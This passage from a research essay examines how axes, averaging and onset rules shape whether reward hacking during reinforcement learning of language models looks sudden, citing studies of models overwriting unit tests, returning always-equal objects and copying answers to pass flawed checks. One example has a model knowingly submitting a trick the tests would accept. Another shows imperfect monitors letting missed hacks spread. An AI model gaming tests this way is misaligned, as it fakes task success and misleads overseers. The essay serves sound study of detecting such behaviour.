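where M is the number of human or simulated comparisons used to train the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore support at most about 2.3 more nats of optimization (ln 10), so the point at which further optimization stops helping depends on the data as well as on the policy. All of these results are about average scores. A single trick could still spread quickly without leaving a visible kink in the average.

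KL is a good axis for comparing runs that move at different speeds. Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The runs followed a single curve when plotted against KL, but would have followed several if plotted against steps. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

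KL divergence is a poor axis for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning reached a similar improvement at a much larger KL divergence. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal.

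Without a penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Such a run looks much the same on a √KL axis as on a step axis. On a plain KL axis, the transition between steps 80 and 100 of a 200-step run would start 16% of the way along and take up 9% of the axis.

For a behavior that takes over most outputs, though, KL has the same circularity as reward. If the behavior's rate on a prompt goes from p₀ to p, then the KL for that prompt must be at least

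p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

If the rate starts at 0.09%, the expression gives 0.4 nats when the rate reaches 10%, 2.8 at 50% and 6.0 at 90%. For comparison, best-of-n with n = 1,000 uses about 5.9 nats. In the two-output model, the expression gives the exact KL, so every growth law produces the same curve on a KL axis. The logistic and squared reference curves would coincide, even though their climbs take 56 steps and 2 steps respectively.

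A behavior limited to a few prompts has the opposite problem. The same rise to 90% on only 1% of prompts needs to add only 0.06 nats to the average. In a run that moves by several nats for other reasons, the rise on those prompts could look nearly vertical, however many steps it took.

### Distance moved by the weights

A behavior might also appear suddenly because the optimizer started taking larger steps. In that case, plotting it against the distance the weights have traveled would make the change look more gradual. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, checked for this during the pretraining of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The same method applies to reinforcement learning.

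Researchers trained BERT three times with different seeds. Each time, some of its attention heads, the parts that determine which other words the model draws on when processing each word, quickly specialized in grammatical relations such as the one between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model began to do much better on BLiMP, a test of whether it can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The training loss fell steeply over the same period, roughly between steps 20,000 and 30,000. This period covers about 3% of the 300,000 steps they analyzed, or 1% of the million-step training schedule.

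Chen and colleagues replotted the loss and both grammar measures against three other quantities, where w_t stands for the weights at step t:

- the size of the weights, ‖w_t‖
- the distance from the starting weights, ‖w_t − w₀‖
- the length of the path so far, Σ ‖w_i − w_(i−1)‖

The jumps remained on every axis. They also remained when accuracy was replaced with continuous scores, such as the probability of the correct sentence relative to the incorrect one. The learning rate is an unlikely cause, since its warm-up ended at step 10,000, well before the jumps, and it fell steadily after that.

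These checks are good evidence that neither larger optimizer steps nor a scoring cutoff created the jumps. But Chen and colleagues judged the jumps from the plots and didn't report how wide the jumps were on each axis. Their rule for dating an onset picks the point where the slope increases most, so it would return a date even for a gentle curve.

The path length is also approximate, because it adds up straight-line distances between saved checkpoints. If the updates pointed in random directions, the straight-line distance would be about 32 times shorter than the actual path after 1,000 updates and 100 times shorter after 10,000. Checkpoints were saved less often later in training, so the approximation may have compressed the later part of the axis and made changes there look steeper.

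A change of axis also can't rule out that the training settings caused the jump in some other way. Chen and colleagues mention evidence that such transitions can come from poorly chosen settings and might disappear with better ones. An axis that depends on the model's performance could also hide the jump. Du and colleagues used pretraining loss as the axis, and on such a plot the jump would spread out because the loss was falling quickly at the same time.

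In reinforcement learning, the training program can add up the size of each update as it runs, which gives the exact path length without saving extra checkpoints. Adding up the learning rate is a rougher substitute. Khatri and colleagues raised the learning rate linearly over the first 100 steps. If a 200-step run did the same and then held it constant, a transition between steps 80 and 100 would start 21% of the way along the summed learning rate axis and take up 12% of it. This check would be worth making when an onset coincides with the end of a warm-up.

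### Logarithmic time

Many plots of training progress use a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each factor of ten, or decade, takes up the same distance. Viering and Loog point out that a linear axis can hide small but important gains, and that common kinds of learning curve become straight lines on logarithmic axes. But the choice of axis also strongly affects how abrupt a change looks.

Take a behavior whose rate follows

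p = t / (t + c)

The rate reaches 10% at t = c/9 and 90% at t = 9c, so the climb covers an 81-fold range of time. If c is 1,000 steps, the rate reaches 10% at step 111, 50% at step 1,000 and 90% at step 9,000. On a linear axis that ends at step 10,000, the climb takes up 89% of the plot and slows down throughout. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1 million steps, the same climb covers only 1.9 of the six decades, less than a third of the plot, and looks like a step with a flat stretch on either side.

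The reason is that the slope on a logarithmic axis is

dp/d(ln t) = t × dp/dt

so the later a change happens, the steeper it looks. A 20-step climb that starts at step 10 covers 0.48 decades. If it starts at step 1,000, it covers 0.009 decades and looks more than 50 times as steep.

A logarithmic axis is still useful for comparing the length of a climb with the wait before it, a comparison that also separates the logistic and squared reference curves. But the result depends on where the count begins. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. On a logarithmic axis of total compute, the whole reinforcement learning run would cover 0.016 decades, and anything the model learned during it would look like a vertical jump.

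Recent work on how reinforcement learning improves with compute mostly uses logarithmic axes. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such runs and fitted their results with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute, R₀ is the starting reward, A is the level at which the reward settles, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its gain, and B is the steepness. With B = 1, the gain follows the same curve as t/(t + c). For any B, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes an 81^(1/B)-fold range of compute.

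| Curve | Range from 10% to 90% | Share of a six-decade axis |
|---|---|---|
| t/(t + c) | 81-fold | 32% |
| Khatri and colleagues' longest run (B = 1.70) | 13-fold | 19% |
| Logistic reference curve | 1.9-fold | 5% |
| Squared reference curve | 1.02-fold | 0.2% |

Khatri and colleagues describe the reward as growing slowly, then accelerating sharply, then leveling off. Most of the slow start comes from the logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the reward gained per GPU-hour peaks when the model has made (B − 1)/(2B) of its total gain. For B = 1.70, the peak comes at only 21% of the total gain, and improvement slows after that.

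These fits don't show what happens early in training, when a rare behavior may start to increase quickly. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, during which the reward rose quickly and almost in a straight line. They also tested the model only every 100 steps, so a fast rise could easily have happened between two tests.

The steepness depends on the axis too. Cheng and colleagues fitted the same formula to two runs on five benchmarks each, and in all ten cases B was higher against steps than against GPU-hours. The largest absolute difference was for their math run on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, where B was 3.05 against steps and 1.71 against GPU-hours. Between 10% and 90% of the gain, the number of steps therefore grew 4-fold, while GPU-hours grew 13-fold.

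Longer rollouts explain only part of that difference. If GPU-hours grow as steps to the power of 1.37, then B should be 1.37 times as high when fitted against steps, or about 2.3. The rest probably comes from noise in the fits. A straight line in the logarithm of compute also fitted the first 200 steps almost as well as the S-shaped formula. The two predictions differed clearly only when Cheng and colleagues extended the runs to step 350, and even then each one did better in some cases. The S-shaped fit is therefore weak evidence of a sudden rise.

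A good fit to the S-shaped formula doesn't rule out a sudden rise either. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, the probability p that the model picks a valid strategy for its training problem grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². This squared law can produce a very abrupt climb if the behavior starts out rare. They prove that the S-shaped formula approximates it well over a limited part of the curve, with errors below 1 percentage point in some cases where the probability rises by as much as 30 points. But the examples they plot start at a probability of 10%. From there, the squared law takes twice as long to reach 90% as to reach 50%, so the rise isn't abrupt.

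### Logarithmic rates

The vertical axis can also hide growth. In the first half of the wait, the squared reference curve rises from 0.09% to 0.18%, which is about a tenth of a millimeter on a linear plot 10 centimeters high. In log-odds, the same change is a rise of 0.69. On a plot of the same height covering log-odds from −7 to 7 (roughly 0.1% to 99.9%), that rise is 5 millimeters and easy to see.

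A log-odds axis also helps distinguish different kinds of flat stretch. The logistic curve becomes a straight line, rising by 0.078 at every step, so it looked flat at first only because the behavior's rate was close to zero. The squared curve still bends sharply upward. Its log-odds rise by about 0.011 per step at the start and about 3 per step around the middle of the climb, so its growth did speed up.

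This only works with enough data. The log-odds of a rate of zero are minus infinity, and 79% of steps with 256 rollouts would contain no hacks at a rate of 0.09%. A common fix is to add half a case to each side and plot

ln((k + 0.5) / (n − k + 0.5))

for k hacks in n rollouts. With n = 256, a step without hacks then appears at −6.2 and a step with one hack at −5.1, while the true value is −7.0. The early part of the plot would jump between two wrong values and could easily look like a plateau.

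Larger samples fix this. The standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), so 10,000 samples from a checkpoint at this rate give an error of about 0.33, and 100,000 give 0.1. Two tests with 10,000 samples each could barely detect a doubling of the rate, while two with 100,000 each would show it clearly.

### A search for jumps in linear time

A logarithmic axis may make a gradual change look sudden, so one test is to look for sudden changes on a linear axis. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, did this with a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model trained on Shakespeare. They trained it with five seeds and generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. They counted a generated word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

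They report a sharp transition between steps 230 and 250, visible in several measures at once. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The ordinary loss curves did not show the transition.

Their more detailed results suggest a slower change. At step 150, the model wrote mostly fragments. Short words such as "to" and "my" appeared by step 250, "you" and "the" became common by step 350, and the word frequencies had settled by step 500. The number of different correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400. These changes span more than half of the 600-step run, and the narrow band marks at most the fastest or most unsettled part of them. Hong and Hong call the same numbers "steps" in some places and "epochs" in others. An epoch normally means a full pass through the training data, which can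 take many steps, so the unit of the axis is unclear.

Their main statistical evidence has a simpler explanation. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and calculated the index of dispersion

D = variance / mean

They treat D = 1 as a sign of random occurrence and D < 1 as a sign of hidden order. Over the run, D fell below 1 for correct words and rose toward 1 for incorrect ones. They interpret this as the model reorganizing how it forms words.

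But a window of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the count has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the mean gives D = 1 − q for correct words, and the same calculation gives D = q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 10% to 90%, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The reported reversal would therefore appear in any model that gradually got more words right, even if it had no hidden order.

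Their other main measure is how far the counts depart from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. This measure also changes automatically with q, so the two measures are not independent confirmation, although Hong and Hong treat them as such.

This doesn't explain the brief spikes they report in both measures around steps 230 to 250, which could be a real disturbance in training. The generation method could also have contributed, since they list greedy decoding as the default, and greedy decoding can exaggerate small changes. A clearer test would sample the text at random and plot the log-odds of a correct word against steps, separately for each seed. If the line stayed straight through step 250, the model would have been improving at a constant rate while its writing seemed to change all at once.

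## Averaging over runs and prompts

Suppose that in every run the hacking rate jumps from zero to 100% of rollouts in a single update, and that the jump is equally likely to happen anywhere between step 60 and step 140. The average over many such runs rises in a straight line over those 80 steps. It passes 50% at step 100 and has a transition width of 64 steps, although no run ever had a hacking rate of 50%. A reader who saw only the average could easily conclude that the model learned to hack gradually.

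### What an average curve measures

If run i jumps at step c_i, the average over N runs is

(number of runs with c_i ≤ t) / N

which is just the share of runs that have jumped by step t. Its slope depends on how closely the onsets cluster and gives no information about how fast any one run changed. If the onsets follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average takes 2.56σ steps to go from 10% to 90%. For the squared reference curve, sampling luck alone gives a σ of about 14 steps. Averaging many repeats would therefore stretch a climb of 2 to 4 steps into one of about 36.

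Real onsets can vary more than that. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five others, the error ranged from 9% to 45% across recipes, excluding the one with no measured spread. If onsets follow a bell curve, an average error of about 25% implies a standard deviation of around 40% of the median. With a median onset at step 100, averaging over runs that each jump instantly would then produce a climb lasting about 100 steps. This estimate is rough because each recipe had only ten runs.

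When each run takes some time to climb, the two kinds of spread combine. If the runs have the same shape and differ only in their timing, then

(spread of the average curve)² = (spread within a run)² + (spread of the onsets)²

where "spread" means the standard deviation of a curve's rise, treated as a distribution over steps. Averaging such runs can make the climb look slower but not faster. A steep average is therefore good evidence that the individual runs were steep, while a gentle one is hard to interpret. An average with a transition width of 56 steps could come from runs that all follow the logistic reference curve at the same time, or from instant jumps whose onsets have a standard deviation of 22 steps.

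Plotting the median across runs at each step avoids some of this. If the runs differ only in timing, the median curve matches the run with the median onset and shows the transition at its true width. But if most runs never develop the behavior, the median stays at zero and hides the runs that do.

### Smooth groups and abrupt animals

Psychologists have argued about this problem for almost a century. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces the objection to averaging to the 1930s. Researchers still averaged over groups of animals, and came to think of learning as slow and gradual.

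Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam challenged that view in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2004. Harris (2011) summarizes their argument in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*. An animal may ignore a signal for many trials and then suddenly respond to it at full strength. Because different animals start at different times, the group average still rises smoothly. If every animal that hasn't started yet has the same chance of starting on each trial, the average is exactly the curve that theories of gradual learning predict. Gallistel and colleagues surveyed several kinds of experiment and found that individual animals learned more abruptly than those theories suggest.

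Harris tested this on 22 rats that learned to expect a food pellet after a 30-second light or sound. Following a suggestion by Gallistel and colleagues, he fitted a flexible curve to each rat's responses and measured its transition width in trials. The width averaged 129 trials, or more than six days of training. Most of these rats changed gradually, as the smooth group curve did. Harris also cites a 2008 study by Kehoe and colleagues, who found that the conditioned eyelid responses of individual rabbits grew continuously.

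Other experiments have found faster changes. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* gives separate curves for 20 rodents, and most of their transitions took about 10 to 20 trials. But the method used a window of 19 trials, so smoothing could account for much of that length. The speed of learning probably varies with the task and the animal, and a group average can't show whether individual animals learned abruptly or gradually.

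### One striking run

Showing a single run avoids the averaging problem, but the run may not be typical. The transition widths of Harris's rats ranged from 7 to 357 trials, so learning would look sudden if a paper showed only the fastest rat and barely finished by the end if it showed only the slowest.

Striking examples are easier to find in an experiment with many runs. If the behavior jumps within a single update in 10% of runs, a team with ten runs has a 65% chance of getting at least one such jump to show in a figure.

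*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* demonstrates this. It trains small models of several sizes to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds for each size, and tests them on sequences up to twice as long as any in training. For each seed, the paper plots accuracy against model size and scores the curve for abruptness. The score is the total improvement divided by the median change between neighboring sizes, so a curve with one large jump among small changes scores highly. Seed 93 gives the most abrupt curve, and seed 205 gives the closest to a straight line. Both come from the same data and training settings, so a paper that showed only one seed could have shown either curve.

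### Two clusters of outcomes

The seeds differ so much because the models' scores fall into two clusters. In another of the paper's experiments, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some models did well and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the average score and the share of successful seeds mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. The main exception to the gradual rise was the change from two layers to three, where highly successful models suddenly became possible.

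A gradual rise in the chance of success can produce a jump in scores. Suppose a failed model scores 5%, a successful one scores 95%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many seeds | 14% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 86% |

A lab that trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. The score would then jump from 5% to 95%, and the lab might report that the ability appears at that size. Another lab could repeat the experiment and find the jump at a different size.

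The clusters also appear in continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. In one test, experimenters randomized the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in 80 different ways, then trained each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. When 5% of the mixture was exam questions, most versions answered almost no questions correctly. At 10%, they split into two clusters, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. The split at 10% was also statistically significant in the models' prediction error, a continuous score. But the clusters mainly separate models that had learned to answer in multiple-choice format from models that hadn't, so they are weaker evidence of a split in knowledge.

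This kind of false jump can't occur between two checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run, because both belong to the same model, but it can occur when a team compares training recipes. If the team tries five learning rates with one run each and finds hacking only at the highest three, it might report a critical learning rate when the odds of hacking actually rise gradually with the learning rate. Averages of final results can also be ambiguous. An average hacking rate of 40% could mean that every model hacks 40% of the time, or that 40% of the models always hack and the rest never do.

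### Random timing within pretraining

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same randomness in training time. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public pretraining checkpoints, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

The tasks included completing a repeated sequence of numbers, continuing a numbered list, and working out which person in a sentence was receiving something. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present once the correct next token was the model's top prediction. They used bisection to find the first checkpoint that met this rule and placed the onset halfway between that checkpoint and the previous one.

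All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the repeated sequence, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different steps. An average over the ten seeds would therefore rise much more slowly than the curve for a single model that learned the task abruptly.

The evidence for random timing is stronger than the evidence for abruptness. Baherwani and colleagues show the jumps by plotting the probability of the correct token for one model per task. This probability stays low and then rises sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. After step 512, the checkpoints are about 1,000 steps apart, so such a rise takes up at most 0.7% of the 143,000 training steps, but it could have taken one step or several hundred.

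They also tested what had changed inside the models by copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. The earlier model then gained most of the improvement, which suggests that it already had much of what it needed for the task, although they had chosen the heads that helped most. These experiments did not involve rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about how reward hacking begins.

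### Behaviors that switch on prompt by prompt

A behavior rate is also an average over prompts, which can hide jumps even within a single run. If the model goes from never hacking to always hacking in a single step on each of 200 prompts, but these jumps are spread evenly over 80 training steps, the overall rate rises by only 1.25 percentage points per step.

Averaging over runs differs from averaging over prompts because no actual model has the average hacking rate of a set of abrupt runs, but a model can have a hacking rate of 50% across its prompts. If the prompts are representative, its users would encounter the behavior half the time. The average over prompts is therefore the right measure of overall risk, even though it can hide how the behavior spreads across them.

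Baherwani and colleagues saw this in a small model trained to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on three input bits. The total error fell in drops separated by plateaus, and each drop came when the model learned one output bit. With 16 outputs the separate drops are visible, but with thousands they would probably blend into a smooth curve. In Pythia, different examples of the same copying task also became solvable at different steps. The attention heads that mattered for one example overlapped with those that mattered for another almost five times as much as chance would predict, so a model can use many of the same heads on several prompts and still learn to solve them at different times.

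Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes without deciding in advance which skill to track. They trained a 9-million-parameter model on three-digit addition and followed the error on each output digit. Grouping digits with similar error curves separated the hundreds from the tens, for example, but did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1. They then split each error curve into parts, each caused by the weights moving in a different direction, and grouped the digits again. In the purest of the new groups, 97% of the digits required a carry, compared with 51% in the best group based on the ordinary curves.

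About a third of the new groups had what Kangaslahti and colleagues call a hidden breakthrough, which came after the overall error had leveled off. However, their dating rule, like the one in the BERT study, gives a date even for a gentle curve. The result is therefore better evidence that an average can hide separate skills than that the model learned each skill abruptly.

A reinforcement learning log can help distinguish the two cases because it has several rollouts for each prompt. Suppose the overall hacking rate is 50%. If every prompt has that rate, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 0.003% chance of being all hacks or no hacks. If half of the prompts always lead to hacks and the rest never do, every group will be all hacks or no hacks. Such groups give GRPO no direct signal about hacking, so any further spread would have to come from prompts with mixed results or from changes elsewhere.

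The share of prompts with mixed results also gives a rough transition width for each prompt. Suppose hacking starts on different prompts at an even pace over 80 steps, and at any moment in that period 10% of the prompts have hacking rates between 10% and 90%. Each prompt then spends about 8 steps in that range, assuming that it passes through the range and doesn't stay there permanently.

The order of the prompts can also create a trend. In one of Deng and colleagues' recipes, the prompts came in order of their hacking rate before training, lowest first. One pass through the 992 prompts takes 62 steps at 16 prompts per step, and a model that never changed would seem to hack more and more over those steps. Testing saved checkpoints on one fixed set of prompts avoids this and lets researchers plot a curve for each prompt.

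### Aligning runs at their onsets

A report on a sudden onset should show each run's own curve, the spread of onset times across runs, and the transition width within each run. It should also state how many runs never reached the onset, because leaving them out makes the behavior look inevitable. Estimating the spread takes a reasonable number of runs. If onset times are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 35% of its true value with five runs and 24% with ten.

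To summarize the shape of the climb, researchers can shift each run so its onset falls at step 0 and then average the curves. Psychologists call this a backward learning curve. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 people who each discovered a rule instantly, but at different times. The ordinary average rose gradually, while the aligned average showed the jump.

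Alignment can also create a jump that never happened. Harris aligned his rats' records at the trial where an algorithm found the clearest change, and the average response rate jumped on the next trial. When he ran the same analysis on simulated rats that learned gradually, with random variation added to each trial, the same jump appeared. The algorithm tends to choose places where a low trial happens to come just before a high one, and alignment puts these chance increases at the same point.

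An onset rule based on a cutoff has a similar bias. Suppose the true hacking rate rises by 1 percentage point per step, and each measurement has a standard error of 6 points, as in a log whose 256 rollouts carry as much information as 64 independent ones. If the onset is the first measurement of at least 50%, every earlier measurement is below 50%, and the one at the onset is usually higher than the true rate. Averaged over many runs aligned at the onset, the measured rate is about 42% just before the onset, 53% at the onset and 46% one step later. The true rate rises by only 2 points over these three measurements.

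The fall back to 46% is a useful warning sign, but some onset rules remove it. Smith and Ell required performance to stay above their criterion, which excludes low scores after the onset as well as high ones before it. They used simulations to check how much this selection affected their results from volunteers learning to sort images into two categories. The volunteers averaged about 55% correct before the onset and 96% after it. Smith and Ell found that almost none of this difference came from the selection, because people close to guessing rarely met the criterion by luck and people who knew the rule rarely fell below it. Alignment can therefore leave a change almost undistorted if the change is large compared with the noise.

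A simple safeguard for a training run is to split the samples from each checkpoint in half, using one half to date the onset and the other to draw the aligned curve. A lucky measurement in the first half may still make the date too early, but it can't raise the curve at that point. In the example above, the curve from the second half would rise by 1 point per step, with no jump. Errors in the dates would make an abrupt change look somewhat more gradual, so researchers should also measure the width separately in each run before averaging.

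## Reward hacking onsets under close measurement

Some reports of sudden reward hacking use one trained network for each point on a curve, while others label every rollout in a run. How finely a report measures the behavior largely determines whether it can show that the change was brief, happened between two checks, was unexpected, or was a literal jump.

### Phase transitions across network sizes

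Pan and colleagues made an early claim of abrupt reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents to control traffic, respond to an epidemic, dose insulin and play an Atari game, using nine combinations of task and flawed proxy reward. In four of the nine, they report a phase transition, a threshold in network size at which the proxy reward rises rapidly and the true reward drops rapidly.

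One of these proxies rewarded the average speed of cars near a highway on-ramp, although the designers wanted short commutes. Smaller networks merged their cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway go faster, which raised the average speed but left the stopped cars stuck.

This jump is between networks that were trained separately, so it has no duration. It is also uncertain how sharp the jump is as network size increases. The sizes span two to four orders of magnitude, and a benchmark that Pan and colleagues built from the traffic and epidemic agents contains 10 to 23 agents per case. If the sizes were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each network would have about 1.2 to 2.8 times as many parameters as the next smaller one. But the benchmark leaves out agents that were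 hard to classify as acceptable or problematic, which are the ones most likely to be partway through a transition.

With so few networks at each size, luck could also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the chance of success mostly rose gradually with model size, even though single seeds showed abrupt jumps. To test the traffic result more finely, one could train many seeds at several sizes around the threshold and plot the share of networks that stop their cars on the ramp.

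Pan and colleagues also varied training time for the Atari game. The true reward at first improved along with the proxy and then got worse, but they don't describe this decline as a phase transition. Their results therefore support only the claim about surprise. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller traffic networks would have expected slightly better or worse merging, not a blocked ramp.

### A coding loophole with a log of every step

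The test-overwriting run in *Steering RL Training* was the starting point for the two reference curves. The post reports only that Qwen3-4B started hacking within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run. The log records a classification for each of the 256 rollouts at every step, so the resolution is as fine as possible.

The post plots these categories for one run but doesn't state the transition width, and the figures in its text are consistent with very different widths. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the training problems. If it still solved about 20% at the onset, hacks began to outnumber correct programs at about 20% of rollouts, well before they reached 50%. A logistic curve that rises from 0.09% to 20% in 90 steps has a width of about 70 steps, while a squared curve through the same two points has a width of about 2 steps.

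The measured onset also depends on how each rollout is labeled. *Steering RL Training* counts a rollout as a hack only if its program fails the real tests and passes its own. By that definition, 79% of evaluation outputs were hacks. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still included the model's own test function, so the model tried to replace the tests about 93% of the time. In their rerun of this environment, Deng and colleagues also count correct programs as hacks if their accompanying tests are harmful, for example because they accept a placeholder answer. With the same cutoff, this broader label could only give the same onset or an earlier one.

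A label can hide the onset completely. In a second loophole that Deng and colleagues studied, a program earned full reward by passing the few example tests in the prompt. Some faulty programs passed these tests from the start, but honest mistakes were much more common among them than answers copied straight into the code. Copied answers became dominant later in training. A team that counted every faulty program that passed would have measured a much higher starting rate and could have missed when the deliberate shortcut took over.

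The same test-overwriting loophole can produce slow onsets as well as fast ones. In one run in *Steering RL Training*, a monitor with 90% accuracy penalized the hacks it caught. It missed a few hacks at around step 50, but hacking didn't reach 20% of rollouts until about step 100. The penalty lowered the average reward for a hack from 3.5 to 0.8, which was only a little above the 0.5 for an ordinary failure.

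Other runs removed flagged rollouts from the update instead of penalizing them. When a poor monitor flagged more than half of the rollouts, the few hacks it missed made up a large share of those left, and hacking could break out within a few steps. *Steering RL Training* reports each of these failures in only one or two runs, so they are examples and don't establish a typical onset width.

Deng and colleagues' forecasts suggest that a team with labeled data from earlier runs could have predicted the hacking. Their simulator adds a small amount to the log-odds of each behavior at every step, with some momentum. It has no mechanism for a literal jump, yet it reproduces the broad shape of the real curves. They also used it to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

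Results from some of the standard problem orders support the two-output model. Hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems at the end gave the model fewer correct programs to learn from, so hacking had less competition. Sampling more rollouts per prompt also made hacking begin earlier, probably because the model found the rare hack more often.

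### The same curves under five onset rules

Studies of reward hacking use different rules to date its onset. Deng and colleagues date it to the point when half of the rollouts are hacks. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), which fixed its rule before its 160-step runs began, requires the 10-step average hacking rate to reach 20% and then stay at or above 10% for 20 steps. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) requires a rise of 5 percentage points over the starting rate at two consecutive evaluations. Beigi, Jin and Huang, in a study of warning signs, require a hacking rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations.

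The table applies these rules to the two reference curves, assuming an evaluation at every step and, for the rule in *Steering RL Training*, a constant 20% of correct programs.

| Onset rule | Logistic curve | Squared curve |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5 percentage points | step 52 | step 88 |
| More hacks than correct programs | step 72 | step 89 |
| Rate of 25% | step 76 | step 90 |
| 10-step average of 20% | step 77 | step 92 |
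| Rate of 50% | step 90 | step 90 |

The dates from the rules differ by 38 steps for the gradual curve and by 4 for the abrupt one. The cutoffs span a much wider range than those Wang and colleagues used. A study that logs every step could report all five dates with almost no extra work, so that readers could judge the abruptness for themselves.

The rule with the 10-step average ignores brief spikes well, but it can confirm an onset only 20 steps after the average passes 20%. If hacking jumped from zero to 80% in a single step, the average would pass 20% two steps later, and the team would have to wait another 20 steps before calling it an onset. This delay is fine for comparing finished runs, but it makes the rule less useful for deciding when to stop a run in progress.

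### Warning signs before frequent hacking

The most detailed evidence that the onset of reward hacking is not a surprise comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained seven models on competitive programming problems with GRPO and used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for most of the analysis. The reward was the share of tests passed, but the test program had three flaws. One let a model pass every comparison with the right answer by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything. They counted an output as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on a complete set.

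At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same problems and candidate solutions and asked it about each solution. Two other AI models graded its answers from 0 to 5 on three abilities:

- correctness self-assessment, or judging whether the solution really solves the problem
- proxy recognition, or predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it
- exploit reasoning, or explaining how a wrong solution could pass

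With a cutoff of 0.25 for each measure, these abilities appeared at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

Beigi and colleagues also combined the three grades into a joint score, the share of known hacks for which the model gets at least 4 on every ability. They took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking and grouped them by joint score and current hacking rate. The table shows the average hacking rate 20 steps later.

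| Joint score | Hacking now below 5% | Hacking now 5% to 15% | Hacking now 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A checkpoint that hardly hacked but had a high joint score was therefore followed by more hacking than one that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score. This is good evidence that the joint score adds information beyond the current hacking rate. But the comparison doesn't hold the training step fixed. Both the score and the hacking rate rise during training, so the high-scoring checkpoints that hardly hacked probably came later than the low-scoring ones. If the runs had similar onsets, a team could have made a fairly good forecast from the training step alone.

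The joint score passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking. Beigi and colleagues call this cutoff descriptive and report that nearby cutoffs give the same order. The cutoffs for the joint score and for hacking are roughly comparable. The joint score rose from roughly 0.15 to 0.77, so 0.35 is about a third of the way up, and a 25% hacking rate is a little more than a third of the way to its ceiling of about 65%. So the joint score probably didn't cross first only because its cutoff was easier to reach.

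But a team that wants to act before hacking reaches 25% has less time. Most of the rise in the average hacking rate came in the last 60 steps, from about step 140. If the rate passed 5% around then, a 5% rule would cut the joint score's lead from 40 steps to about 16, and exploit reasoning's lead from about 60 steps to fewer than 40.

The first hack can come before any of these measures passes its cutoff. In one of Beigi and colleagues' examples, the model used the always-equal trick at step 40, before proxy recognition or exploit reasoning had passed its cutoff. Its reasoning at that point treated the trick as a correct solution. By step 140, the model acknowledged that the trick did not solve the problem and submitted it anyway because the tests would accept it. High scores therefore indicate that hacking is about to become frequent and deliberate, but the model can stumble on a hack well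 before that.

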